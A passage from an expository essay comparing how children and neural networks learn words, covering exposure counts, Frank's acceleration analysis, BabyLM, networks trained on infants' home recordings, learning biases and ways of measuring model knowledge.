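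Willkomm and colleagues also gave the network two rules of familiar types, one that reversed its parts and one that kept them in order, and tested it on instructions that applied them in the order reverse, keep, reverse. It got none right, usually responding as if all three steps were reversals. When they posed the inner part and the outer step as separate questions, it answered both correctly 98.8% of the time. Lake and Baroni's caveat about unfamiliar languages doesn't apply to this failure, because the network's training had included both types of rule and instructions of that length.

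Defenders of MLC can reply that people aren't perfectly systematic either, and that a model of people should be judged by whether it fails where they fail. That standard is fair, but there is little evidence of where people fail. Lake and Baroni tested people on only ten instructions, and Willkomm and colleagues note that nobody knows how people would do on their harder ones. Goodale and Mascarenhas didn't test anyone, but they are probably right to expect that people would easily fill in "four times" between three and five. It is less clear how people would do on the three-step sequences, since they would have to work out from shorter examples which rule applies first, and many might get confused.

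The critics also have an objection that no test score could answer. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network might behave systematically, but they wanted an explanation of why every human mind does. MLC's explanation is practice, which doesn't guarantee that a learner can handle combinations it hasn't practised. Whether this counts against MLC depends on whether human systematicity is as complete as Fodor and Pylyshyn assumed, and the missing human experiments would help answer that question.

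### Adults and children

The participants were all adults working online. They had spent decades combining words, and many had presumably learned some algebra or programming. Lake and colleagues chose rules that no single English word expresses so that people couldn't translate them, but people could still use their general skill at working out rules from examples. An adult's 23 minutes with the new language correspond to the network's reading of 14 examples, and everything the adult had learned before corresponds to the network's 100,000 practice episodes, which it went through 50 times.

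Lake and Baroni say that no child learns from thousands of artificial grammars. They suggest that children might still improve through looser practice, because children keep meeting new words and have reasons to use them immediately in new combinations. They note that young children can't yet combine functions as adults do, and that children get better at learning words as they grow. Both facts fit the idea, but children's memory and attention also improve over the same years, and either could produce the same change.

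## How many exposures a word takes in children and in models

If children get better at learning words as they grow, the number of times they have to hear one should fall with age. One-shot learning is certainly not how they get first words such as "book". Frank estimates how many times children have heard a word by the time they say it:

exposures = words heard per month × age in months when half of children say the word × the word's share of speech to children.

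By Frank's average, a child hears 561,000 words a month. At that rate, if a word makes up one in every 5,000 she hears, she will have heard it about 2,000 times by 18 months. She will have heard a word a hundred times rarer about 40 times by her third birthday.

These totals show how often a child had heard a word before she said it, which may be far more often than she needed to hear it to learn it. She may have understood "book" for months before saying it. Many of the exposures would have come in conversations she only overheard, or when no book was in sight. Others may have helped her relearn the word after forgetting it, since two-year-olds can forget a new word within five minutes.

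### How much language children and models get

Frank's average comes from hand-transcribed recordings of 42 children, who heard about 1,537 words an hour. A child who hears speech at that rate for 12 hours a day hears about 6.7 million words a year. Frank also cites work published in 2023 that gives a range across children of 1.2 million to 12 million words a year.

Most estimates of this kind extrapolate from short recordings. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026) instead recorded 17 infants in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day, over a median of 944 days. It yielded between 2,000 and 6,000 hours of speech per child, compared with the 61 hours of video that Vong and colleagues had from one child. In eight of the homes, stretches of continuous talk contained between 2,670 and 3,806 words an hour. That is about twice Frank's figure, partly because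 it leaves out the quiet parts of the day. Eight such hours a day would total about ten million words a year.

According to The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*, large language models are typically trained on over a trillion words, and a child would have to hear 200 million words a day until age 13 to match that. *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, estimates that a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. Using Frank's average, the figure for Llama-3, the model in the Minnow experiments, is about two million years.

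These figures overstate how inefficiently models learn, because a large model also learns dozens of languages, several programming languages and much of what is in an encyclopedia. A more useful question is what a model can learn from the amount of language a child hears. Researchers have competed on this in the BabyLM Challenge since 2023, with one track for models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard, and another for models trained on 10 million.

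The entry that won both text-only tracks in 2024 combined two kinds of training, predicting the next word as GPT does and filling in missing words as BERT does. One 2023 winner recombined sentences from the permitted text to make more training examples. Putting easy texts before hard ones mostly didn't help. A 2024 entry's approach worked better: it kept the order of the texts but changed which words the model had to fill in, starting with nouns and verbs. No team beat the organisers' own models in the 2024 track that added images.

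BabyLM scores each model once, after training, so it shows how much a model has learned from a fixed amount of text, but not whether the model needed fewer examples of a word later in training than at the start.

### Drops in a bucket

In August 2026, Frank compared whether and how learning speeds up in children and in language models. The comparison starts from a common picture of vocabulary growth in which each word is a bucket. A drop falls into the bucket whenever the child hears the word, and she knows the word once the bucket is full. Her vocabulary can shoot up even if all the drops are the same size, because many middle-sized buckets fill at about the same time. Bob McMurray used this idea in 2007 to explain the "vocabulary explosion" of early childhood without supposing that children start to learn in a new way.

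Frank wanted to know whether the drops get bigger. In the model, child i has an ability θᵢ, word j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the child says the word is

P = exp(θᵢ − δⱼ) / [1 + exp(θᵢ − δⱼ)].

Ability grows with age t, in months:

θᵢ(t) = ξᵢ + κᵢ log(t/18) + log H.

H is the number of waking hours in a month, which Frank sets at 365 for everyone, and ξᵢ is how efficiently the child learns at 18 months. The exponent κᵢ (kappa) controls how fast ability grows after that. If κ is 1, the odds that a child says a word rise in proportion to her age, which Frank takes to mean that every exposure counts the same. If κ is more than 1, later exposures count for more.

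Suppose an 18-month-old has a 9% chance of saying "giraffe". By 24 months, her chance would be 12% with a κ of 1 and 76% with a κ of 12.

Frank fitted the model to reports on 1,841 children aged eight to 36 months. Their parents had filled out a standard checklist at least three times, marking the words their child said. Repeated reports help distinguish ξ from κ, because a child with a large vocabulary on a single occasion could have a high value of either. The average κ in the five datasets ranged from 10.6 to 13.3, and the fitted model estimated κ to be above 1 for 99.5% of children. Frank also predicted a later report for 371 Norwegian children from their earlier ones. With five earlier reports, a model with acceleration predicted better than one without for 92% of the children.

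Frank trained small GPT-2 language models on up to 24 million words of English from CHILDES, roughly what a three-year-old has heard. During training, a model's surprisal at a word such as "giraffe" falls along an S-shaped curve, and the steepness of that curve serves as the model's κ. The median over 609 checklist words was 1.16. Because these models went through the same text up to 20 times, Frank also trained 180 separate models on 18 different amounts of text, starting at half a million words. They showed no acceleration either, and neither did four older networks of different designs, trained on books and Wikipedia.

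Frank had used different formulas for children and models, which could have caused the difference. The table shows the results of Frank applying the models' formula to the children's data too. Averaging over children who learn a word at different ages makes the curve flatter than any one child's, so the last column corrects for this.

| Learners | κ from the accumulator | κ from the models' formula | The same, corrected |
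| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 639 American children | 11.5 | 10.2 | 10.4 |
| 152 American children | 12.9 | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| 162 American children | 10.6 | 6.3 | 10.7 |
| 792 Norwegian children | 13.3 | 7.9 | 13.8 |
| 96 Japanese children | 11.6 | 10.2 | 11.9 |
| GPT-2 models | | 1.2 | |

A further comparison used all the words together. After training on D words of text, a model's average surprisal was close to

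L = E + B / D^β,

where E is the surprisal that no amount of training would remove, B is a constant and β was about 0.32. Each doubling of the text therefore removed about a fifth of the surprisal that was still removable, whether the model went from one million words to two or from ten million to 20. When Frank calculated a similar quantity from the probabilities that children would say each word, it rose with age.

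### What a high kappa shows

The difference between 1 and 12 is enormous, and using one formula doesn't make it go away. But κ may not measure acceleration, because it also sets how predictable the age of learning a word is. Take a group of children with the same ξ and κ, and a word that half of them say by 24 months. According to Frank's formula, the middle half of the group learns the word between the ages of

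24 / 3^(1/κ) and 24 × 3^(1/κ) months.

The range is eight months to six years with a κ of 1, but only 22 to 26 months with a κ of 12. Children are closer to the second range, so a κ of 1 was bound to fit the data poorly.

A learner for whom every exposure counts the same can be just as predictable. Suppose a child says "giraffe" after 50 useful exposures, which come at random moments but at a steady average rate. Some gaps between them are long and others short, but over 50 exposures these differences largely cancel, and the age at which she reaches the fiftieth varies by only about 14%. If a word takes k useful exposures, the curve has a steepness at its midpoint of roughly

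4 √(k / 2π),

which is about 11 for k = 50. So a child who fills large buckets with equal drops would get a κ of about 11, with no acceleration at all. A κ near 1 would mean that a single lucky drop fills the bucket. Frank also fitted a version in which some words could have steeper curves than others, and κ stayed far above 1, but any steepness that all words share still counts towards κ.

The models' low κ has a related problem, which is that a parent either marks a word or doesn't, while a model's surprisal falls gradually. Frank could choose a level of surprisal at which a model counts as knowing "giraffe", then record what share of the models trained on each amount of text had reached it. Models trained on the same text tend to be similar, so that share might rise from 0% to 100% over a narrow range of training amounts, which would give a high κ. Until someone tries this, it is hard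 to know how much of the gap comes from the learners rather than the measurements.

Age is also only a rough substitute for experience. Frank checked recordings from four other projects and found that the amount of speech children hear per hour hardly changes with age, so total input grows roughly in proportion to age. But young babies probably learn little about meanings from what they hear. If useful exposure began at ten months, a 20-month-old's useful experience would be growing twice as fast as her age in percentage terms, and a κ of 12 would shrink to about 6. The analysis also relies on parents' reports of what children say, and a child who says more words may have gained better control of her mouth as well as more vocabulary. Frank acknowledges this and wants to repeat the analysis with direct tests of vocabulary.

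The falling number of exposures is better evidence of acceleration, because it depends much less on the scale of κ. Frank estimates that children have heard later-learned words far fewer times than earlier ones by the time they say them. The trend was clearest for nouns, where age accounted for 38% of the variation, and weak for verbs, at 7%. Some of the trend may come from the checklist, which consists of words many toddlers say. A rare word gets on the list only if toddlers can learn it from few exposures, so rare words that take many exposures are missing. Teaching the same made-up words to children of different ages, with a controlled number of repetitions, would avoid this problem.

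### Maturation or learning to learn

Frank offers two explanations for why children might need fewer exposures as they get older. One is that memory, attention and processing speed improve over the first three years. The other is that children learn how to learn words. They discover that things with the same name tend to share a shape, use familiar words and grammar to interpret new words, and get better at working out what a speaker means.

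Frank thinks that simple changes in what children hear are a less likely cause. Parents don't usually adjust their speech closely to a child's level, and arranging training text from simple to difficult has mostly failed to help language models, including the BabyLM entries. Richer conversations with older children could still contribute.

*Continuous developmental changes in word recognition and language learning across early childhood* (Frank, Marchman and colleagues, July 2026), an eye-tracking study, provides evidence that children process speech faster as they get older. In the usual eye-tracking test, described in *Improving the robustness of infant lexical processing speed measures*, a child sees two or more pictures of familiar objects and hears the name of one. People tend to look at an object when they hear its name, so the child's gaze shows whether she recognises the word and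 how quickly.

Single experiments usually test a small number of children in a narrow age range, so Frank, Marchman and colleagues combined data from many experiments in a database with over 30 million measurements of eye movements. Children's word recognition improved continuously from infancy to the age of five, becoming faster, more accurate and more consistent. These improvements were closely associated with vocabulary size.

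The speed of word recognition could matter a lot for learning, because speech is gone as soon as someone has said it. A child who is still working out "giraffe" when her father gets to "is munching" may miss the chance to learn "munching". But the study can't show whether children recognise words faster because their brains are more mature or because they have had more practice with the words. A large vocabulary might also cause fast recognition rather than result from it.

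In 2009, Chris Mitchell and Bob McMurray simulated learners for whom each known word made the next ones easier to learn. As Frank describes it, this changed the timing and shape of vocabulary growth but could not make it accelerate unless the mix of easy and hard words already did. Accelerating vocabulary growth is therefore poor evidence for learning to learn. However, the result is about total vocabulary, so it doesn't rule out that known words reduce the number of exposures a new one needs.

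Children who move to another country at age four could help separate the explanations. They have a four-year-old's memory and speed and know in general how words work, but they know hardly any words of the new language when they arrive. If they needed thousands of exposures to their first words, as toddlers seem to, knowledge of the particular language would matter more than maturation.

Language models don't mature in this sense, since a network's size and design usually stay fixed during training. They might learn to learn, perhaps through exercises like Minnow's, but Frank's κ describes how words accumulate in a model's weights over training. A model that had become very good at using a new word introduced in its prompt could still have a κ of 1.

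### Networks trained on infants' first thousand days

In November 2026, a different study seemed to show that networks can keep pace with children after all. The growth of the networks' vocabulary almost completely matched that of real children, according to Anastasia Kuznetsova-Fantoni's article in the Russian magazine N + 1, *Neural network trained on audio recordings of a thousand days of infants' language environment*. The study appeared in Science. *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026), a version from March, gives the methods.

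Researchers trained a separate network for each of eight children from the First 1,000 Days recordings. The homes were noisy, so they first transcribed the speech around each child and had a computer read it aloud in clear female voices. One part of the network sorted the sound into 512 kinds of short unit, and another learned to predict the next unit. Both parts started with random weights and no knowledge of English. They trained each network on the speech in its original order, using two hours a day at first and eight once the child was 14 months old.

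After each day's speech, the program replayed a sample of earlier speech to the network, favoring recent days. Raviv and colleagues compare this to how the sleeping brain is thought to replay the day's experience. The network processed 25 to 40 times as much speech as the child's day contained. The child they call Coral heard about ten million words a year, so her network processed at least 250 million words for each year. With only one to five passes, it struggled to learn words. With a tenth of the daily recordings, it had learned none of the 649 checklist words by 24 months, and with 30% it had learned 80.

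The networks' curves were close to the children's. The children understood half of the checklist words at ages between about 12 and 22 months, and each network reached half at nearly the same age as its child. From 10% of the words to 90%, the timing differed by an average of 22 days.

Much of this agreement comes from the way Raviv and colleagues set up the training. They used each child's own vocabulary curve to choose three settings:

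- how often the network updated its weights, based on the age at which the child understood 50 words
- when the word-learning part began to learn at full speed, based on the age at which the child understood about half the list
- how much speech to replay, based on which amount made the two curves most similar

The networks didn't predict when a child would know half the words, because that age was used in their training. The steepness of the curves was a better test, because no setting was tied to it as directly. The networks matched the children only partly on this test, starting later and then learning faster. The children's curves are also partly extrapolated. After 16 months, parents no longer reported which words their child understood, so for the slower children even the halfway age is an estimate.

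The criterion for learning a word also differs. A network got credit for "giraffe" after it confidently predicted the sound of the word 15 times in speech it had not yet trained on. It had no images and could not have picked out a giraffe. The count carried over from week to week, so a word stayed on the list even if the network later got worse at predicting it. This measure can't show one-shot learning, because a word must occur at least 15 times to qualify.

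The two studies are compatible because Frank's finding of constant proportional returns applies to models trained in the ordinary way, while Raviv and colleagues changed the training as it went along. Their networks at first made only tiny adjustments when predicting the next sound, and the adjustments grew along an S-shaped curve timed to each child. In Frank's terms, the returns grew because the experimenters increased the size of the adjustments. This result is consistent with the explanation that children's learning speeds up as they mature, but it doesn't show that experience alone would speed up a network's learning.

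Raviv and colleagues could still make the missing comparison with their networks. They tested each one every week on new speech, so they could calculate κ for individual words with Frank's formula. If they then trained the same networks with adjustments of constant size, the difference in κ would show how much of the acceleration came from the schedule and how much from what the networks had already learned.

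## What would count as a shared learning bias

If children need fewer exposures to later words partly because they have learned how to learn, they must have picked up some expectations about words. Researchers have disagreed for decades about where these expectations come from. The dispute matters when comparing children with networks, because a child and a network can both pick the right dax for different reasons.

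### Where children's expectations come from

Markman (1991), in *The whole-object, taxonomic, and mutual exclusivity assumptions as initial constraints*, argued that children could not learn words as fast as they do without biases. Even an intelligent adult "would never be able to settle on the meaning of a word" by considering every possible meaning and waiting for evidence against all but one. Two-year-olds can process much less information than adults, so they need first guesses that are usually right. Markman discussed three assumptions that could supply these guesses: a new word names a whole object, it extends to other things of the same kind, and each object has only one name.

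This argument shows that children need some bias, but not that they are born with these three. Markman acknowledged conflicting evidence about whether children have them when they begin learning words. The 14-month-olds in Halberda's study did not yet show mutual exclusivity.

*Constraint on word‐learning constraints* points out that the assumptions are also wrong for many words. To learn "Fido", a child must not extend the name to other dogs. To learn "sand", she has to ignore shape, and to learn "animal", she has to accept a second name for a dog. A theory of built-in constraints therefore has to explain how children know when to set them aside. Grammar sometimes helps, since English speakers say "a cup" but not "a sand".

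Linda Smith and her colleagues think that children learn what to attend to. Once a toddler has learned enough names for things with similar shapes, she attends to shape automatically when someone names a new thing, without any belief about how words work. They call this "on-the-job training for attention" in the title of their 2002 training study, which supports the idea directly because it changed what the children experienced.

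Eve Clark, Michael Tomasello and Paul Bloom emphasise the speaker, as in Clark's explanation of mutual exclusivity. Tomasello stresses joint attention, in which a child and an adult both understand that they are attending to the same thing. Bloom argued that general abilities, especially working out what other people have in mind, can explain much of what Markman attributed to constraints on words. According to Frank's encyclopedia entry, researchers still disagree about when this kind of understanding begins. Some think infants first link words to things by simple association and only gradually realise that people use words to communicate, while others think infants understand this from early on.

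Joshua Tenenbaum treats word learning as probabilistic inference over structured knowledge of the world. "Humans are intelligent from the start," he said at an event that MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences described in 2025, and he wants to build machines that also start with basic models of the world. This approach can include the others, with Markman's assumptions serving as the prior and Clark's reasoning about speakers determining the likelihood. The same flexibility makes it hard to refute, because some prior will fit almost any set of answers. It makes a risky prediction only when researchers fix the prior in advance or measure it separately.

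An innate bias also doesn't have to be about language. At the same event, the computer scientist Jacob Andreas said that what evolution gives infants has "very little to do with language" and reflects more general problems of reasoning and learning.

Researchers including Brenden Lake, Kazuki Irie and Jacob Russin study how networks can acquire biases by practising on many small learning problems, as Minnow and the network that learned coloured-circle languages did. Cacioli connects this idea with Tenenbaum's. The variety of the practice languages gives a network the kind of information that Kemp's model represents with α, the number that describes how mixed each category tends to be. But Kemp and colleagues built into their model the assumption that there was such a number to estimate, whereas a network has to learn what the problems have in common.

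Rowland, Westermann and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing language*, propose a framework in which children build their knowledge of language from experience. It puts more weight on how children learn than on how much they hear. As the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics explains, children explore objects with their hands and mouths, crawl towards interesting toys and point at things. A baby who starts pointing at dogs will probably hear "dog" more often, so her interests help determine her training data. A network trained on video of her day gets the results of her choices but has no control over what is recorded. The framework is meant for building theories, and separate experiments would be needed to measure how much faster children learn because they can choose.

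### What a trained network can show

Linguists have long had a version of this dispute about grammar. The "poverty of the stimulus" argument holds that what children hear is too limited to explain the grammar they learn, so they must have some innate knowledge. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) distinguishes two claims. The strong claim is that no learner could acquire grammar from examples without innate knowledge of it, and the weaker claim is that children couldn't do so from the examples they get. One model that learns grammar from a trillion words refutes the strong claim but has no bearing on the weaker one, because no child hears that many words.

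*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) similarly concludes that the strong claims "do not hold up very well to scrutiny", but that the evidence against the weaker ones is still tentative. Testing the weaker claims requires input roughly like a child's in kind and amount, which is why Vong and Lake trained networks on recordings from individual children.

If a network that starts with random weights acquires a shape bias from named objects, then a learner can develop that bias without having it built in. Children might still acquire it differently, or be born with it.

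Even a network with random weights has biases, because its design and training method make some patterns easier to learn than others. In Gulordava's experiments, for example, models trained on the same transcripts showed much stronger mutual exclusivity when words competed for objects during training. *On the proper role of linguistically-oriented deep net analysis in linguistic theorizing* (2021) criticises researchers who treat networks as blank slates in arguments about nature and nurture. A network's success therefore shows that the data was enough for a learner with that design.

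A network's failure to show a bias supports an equally narrow conclusion. Gandhi and Lake's networks matched new words to familiar objects, but other training methods reversed the result, so the failure was not evidence that mutual exclusivity must be innate. Failures are more informative when researchers have tried many designs on realistic data and can explain what went wrong.

Researchers can also add a proposed bias to a network and see whether it helps. *What can linguistics and deep learning contribute to each other?* (2018) describes such a test with English questions. "My walrus that will eat can giggle" becomes "Can my walrus that will eat giggle?" A learner who moves the first auxiliary verb to the front would incorrectly produce "Will my walrus that eat can giggle?" Networks without an explicit bias towards sentence structure did better than would be expected if such a bias were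 strictly necessary, but adding one helped. An innate constraint could therefore help children even if some learner can manage without it.

Networks may also suggest biases that nobody had thought to look for in people. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, gives the example of information locality, roughly the tendency for words that help predict each other to be close together. The reply argues that we can learn about such a bias from a model that doesn't share all of people's other biases.

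### Putting a Bayesian preference into a network

Tenenbaum's approach describes what a learner prefers, and meta-learning is one way for a network to acquire preferences. McCoy and Griffiths combined the two in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025). They started with a Bayesian model that assigns a probability to each of many artificial languages, such as one consisting of AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. Languages with short definitions get a high probability, which biases the model toward simple rules.

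They then drew 25,000 languages from this distribution and used them to choose a network's starting weights. For each language L, a copy of the network trained briefly on some of its strings and took a test on others. The procedure adjusted the original starting weights w₀ to reduce

Σ_L loss_L(T_L(w₀)),

where T_L(w₀) stands for the weights after brief training on L, and loss_L measures the errors on the test. The result is a starting point from which a little training goes a long way. Minnow uses a new word without changing its weights, whereas this network learns each new language by changing them.

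On 56 languages it hadn't practised, the network learned from few examples nearly as well as an earlier Bayesian model by Yang and Piantadosi. An ordinary network of the same design needed about ten times as many examples as the Bayesian model. McCoy and Griffiths also trained both networks on 8.5 million words of speech to children, which would have been far too much for the Bayesian model. With all the text, practice made almost no difference to perplexity (19.67 against 19.75). With one thirty-second of the text and a much smaller network, it lowered perplexity from 57.4 to 51.2. This pattern makes sense because a bias should matter most when data are scarce, but the benefit did not appear for every combination of network size and amount of text.

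McCoy and Griffiths say that they use meta-learning only to give a network a bias, and that people may have acquired theirs in another way. Meta-learning could correspond to evolution, early childhood or neither. The experiment also concerns patterns in strings of symbols, not the meanings of words.

Two groups of researchers disagree about what the network gained from the practice. In *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*, Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025) gave networks practice on sets of languages that favoured either simple or more complex rules. The networks that practised on complex languages learned just as well afterwards as the others, although they should have learned worse if practice gives networks a preference for the kind of rules they practised on. Practice on one language could help as much as practice on 5,000 if that language required something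 like counting, as in strings with equal numbers of a's, b's and c's. Networks of another design, which can't learn to count in this way, gained nothing from the practice.

Goodale and colleagues conclude that practice gives a network useful mechanisms, such as counters, rather than a preference for simplicity. But they did not look inside the networks for counters, and several of their nine test languages closely resembled the practice languages, which may have made practice on a single language look more useful than it would be for less similar languages. Still, their results show that a network can learn as if it preferred simple rules without having acquired that preference.

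The second objection concerns the word "prior". A Bayesian learner looking for the best single hypothesis h to explain data D minimises

−log P(D | h) − log P(h),

so the prior, P(h), counts throughout learning. Well, Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors*", point out that McCoy and Griffiths's network minimises only the first term when it learns a new language. Its practice affects where it starts, and it stays near that point because training stops after six to 15 passes through small sets of examples. When Well and colleagues trained it for 55 passes, it increasingly fitted the examples at the expense of new strings. A Bayesian learner would not do this, because going through the same ten strings again provides no new evidence.

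They also tested whether the network had learned the rule that a string must have n a's followed by n b's. After training on ten strings with n no higher than 4, it correctly predicted where such strings should end for n up to 51. That is impressive generalisation, but the network had not found the exact rule, which works for every n. Even after training on 100,000 strings, it succeeded only up to n = 45.

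Good starting weights and a short training period count as an inductive bias, but not strictly as a Bayesian prior. The difference affects behaviour because this kind of bias can wear off as the learner goes over the same examples again.

### Telling a shared bias from a shared answer

Two learners can agree on one test and have different biases. In the earlier example, there are 20 dogs, 5 of them Dalmatians. Suppose Ann and Ben consider only the meanings "Dalmatian" and "dog". Ann thinks that new words are four times as likely to have the narrow meaning, but she assumes that the speaker would have pointed at the same dogs whatever the word meant. Ben has no preference between the meanings, but he assumes that the speaker picks examples at random from everything the word covers. After one Dalmatian, both give "Dalmatian" a probability of 80%. After three, Ann is still at 80%, while Ben is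 at 98.5%, because each Dalmatian multiplies his odds by four.

Changing the evidence can reveal a difference between Ann and Ben that a test with one Dalmatian can't. Changing a learner's earlier experience can also reveal such differences. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) notes that researchers can train a network from scratch on altered language, which they can't do with a child. For children, they must rely on short training studies like Smith's or on differences between families and societies. Bilingual networks, for example, generally showed weaker mutual exclusivity than monolingual ones, as bilingual infants do. A finding in Frank's encyclopedia entry provides a harder test. Adults in different societies talk to children at very different rates, yet on average the children seem to learn words on about the same timetable. A model that learned much more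 slowly with less speech directed to it would not match them, unless it could also learn from overheard speech, as children may do.

A preference measured in a network may also depend partly on the order of its training input. *What Kind of Language is Easy to Language-Model Under Curriculum Learning?* (2026) reports that starting networks on short sentences slightly weakened the match between the word orders they learned easily and those common in the world's languages.

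Mistakes are another source of evidence, but agreement needs a baseline. If two learners each answer 80% of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, they will still be both right or both wrong on

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

of the questions. Only agreement above 68% suggests that they find the same questions hard, and even that could come from a few badly drawn pictures. It is more telling if they choose the same wrong answer for a reason that a theory predicted. The mistakes also have to arise without help, unlike those of Lake and Baroni's network, whose training included them.

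The order in which children and networks learn is another test of a shared bias. Halberda's infants knew some words before they showed mutual exclusivity, so a network with the same kind of bias should also acquire it after its first words. Vocabulary size is a better measure for this comparison than time, since a month has no obvious equivalent in training. But *Language acquisition* (2023), which compares the learning stages of children and language models, notes that a network's design and the frequency of sentence types in its training text can both affect the order in which it learns. If children and models both learn common patterns first, a shared order is weak evidence of a shared bias. It would be better evidence if both learned some rare pattern early or some common one late.

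Researchers can also compare the learners' internal mechanisms. Cacioli cites work by Kawata and colleagues in which varied training data led transformers to find information by its content, while less varied data led them to rely on its position. Both methods can give correct answers on familiar material, but relying on position fails when the arrangement changes. Researchers can look for such mechanisms in a network and disable them to test their effects. They can't do this with toddlers, so evidence about toddlers' mechanisms has to come from less direct measures, such as where they look before choosing.

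Two learners can share a bias without sharing a mechanism, because the definition concerns which generalisations a learner prefers. A network that shares children's bias could therefore be used to predict how they will extend a new noun even if its mechanism is different, but using it to explain how children do this also requires evidence about the mechanism.

### Asking a model or measuring its probabilities

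Before deciding that a model lacks a bias, researchers need a suitable way to measure it. They can compare the probabilities a model gives two sentences, or they can ask it which sentence is better. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared these methods in six models from the Flan-T5 and GPT-3 families. For example, after "The archer released the", they checked whether the models gave "arrow" a higher probability than "interview", then asked the models which word was more likely to come next.

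Measuring probabilities nearly always gave better results than prompting, and the two methods agreed less as the questions became less like ordinary next-word prediction. Hu and Levy conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant knowledge. They compare this to the distinction linguists draw between competence (what a speaker knows) and performance (what she does on a particular occasion). The linguist Roni Katzir had argued that this distinction doesn't apply to language models, because extra time can't help them correct a mistake as it can a person. Hu and Levy reply that worked examples or written-out reasoning can correct such errors, so the information may already have been in the model.

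Results from more recent models complicate their advice. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, tested 17 models on 282 pairs of sentences that differed only in emphasis. If a pub serves drinks at the bar and nowhere else, "Larry's Pub only serves drinks at the BAR" is right and "Larry's Pub only serves DRINKS at the bar" is not. In every model, the measured probabilities favored the right sentence more often than chance, while small models did poorly when asked to choose between the two sentences. But the best score, 95.3%, came from asking Google's Gemma 4 31B to choose.

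Pasternak's explanation is that models rarely emphasise words without a reason, so any sentence with sudden capitals gets a low probability, which is a poor guide to whether the emphasis is right. Replacing the capitals and other usual markers with random symbols generally hurt the probability scores more than the forced choices, which supports this explanation. Made-up words are also rare in ordinary text, so probabilities might underestimate how well large models have learned a new word like "dax", though Pasternak didn't test this.

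Prompting a model and measuring its probabilities may not test the same knowledge. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) examined 21 open models and found no evidence that a model's answers about language predicted its own probabilities better than they predicted those of a very similar model. Pasternak suggests that probabilities are more like a test of production and prompts more like a test of comprehension. Psychologists already distinguish the words a child says from those she understands. On Pasternak's view, asking a model to choose between two objects is the closest match to a toddler pointing at one of them, and the probability a model gives to an object's name is the closest match to a toddler naming it.

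### What each learner brings to the test

Even a well-chosen test requires abilities besides the one it is meant to measure. A toddler may know which object is the dax and still reach for a more exciting toy. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, found a similar problem in models, which scored lower on analogies, reasoning problems, word prediction and judgments of grammar when the method of testing demanded more of them. The difference was largest for models that were small or had less training. So if a bias seems to grow with a child's age or a model's size, part of the growth may come from getting better at taking the test. Researchers can check this by giving the same learners an easier version of the test and seeing whether the difference across ages or sizes shrinks.

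The choice of people to compare a model with also matters. A model that matches adults, as in the experiments on composed instructions, may have the biases of an experienced speaker, but the match doesn't show how children acquire those biases. The relevant comparison for that question is with children around the age when a bias first appears.

Large chatbots are a poor choice for studying where the ability to learn words comes from, whatever their scores. McCoy and Griffiths point out that such a model has already learned from enormous amounts of human language, so nobody can tell whether it succeeds because of its biases or its experience. Limiting the training text helps, but *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* notes that the BabyLM Challenge limited the amount of text but not how many times a model could go through it.

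Even a network trained on exactly as much language as a child hears would start out differently from the child, because evolution has shaped a newborn's brain, while a new network's weights are random. To address this, McCoy and Griffiths suggest using their method to give networks different candidate biases, then training them all on the language that children hear to see which one learns most like a child. For word learning, one network might start with a preference for whole objects, another with a tendency to follow a speaker's gaze, and a third with neither. All three would also need the visual input a child gets, and the researchers would have to choose the tests of childlike learning before training began.
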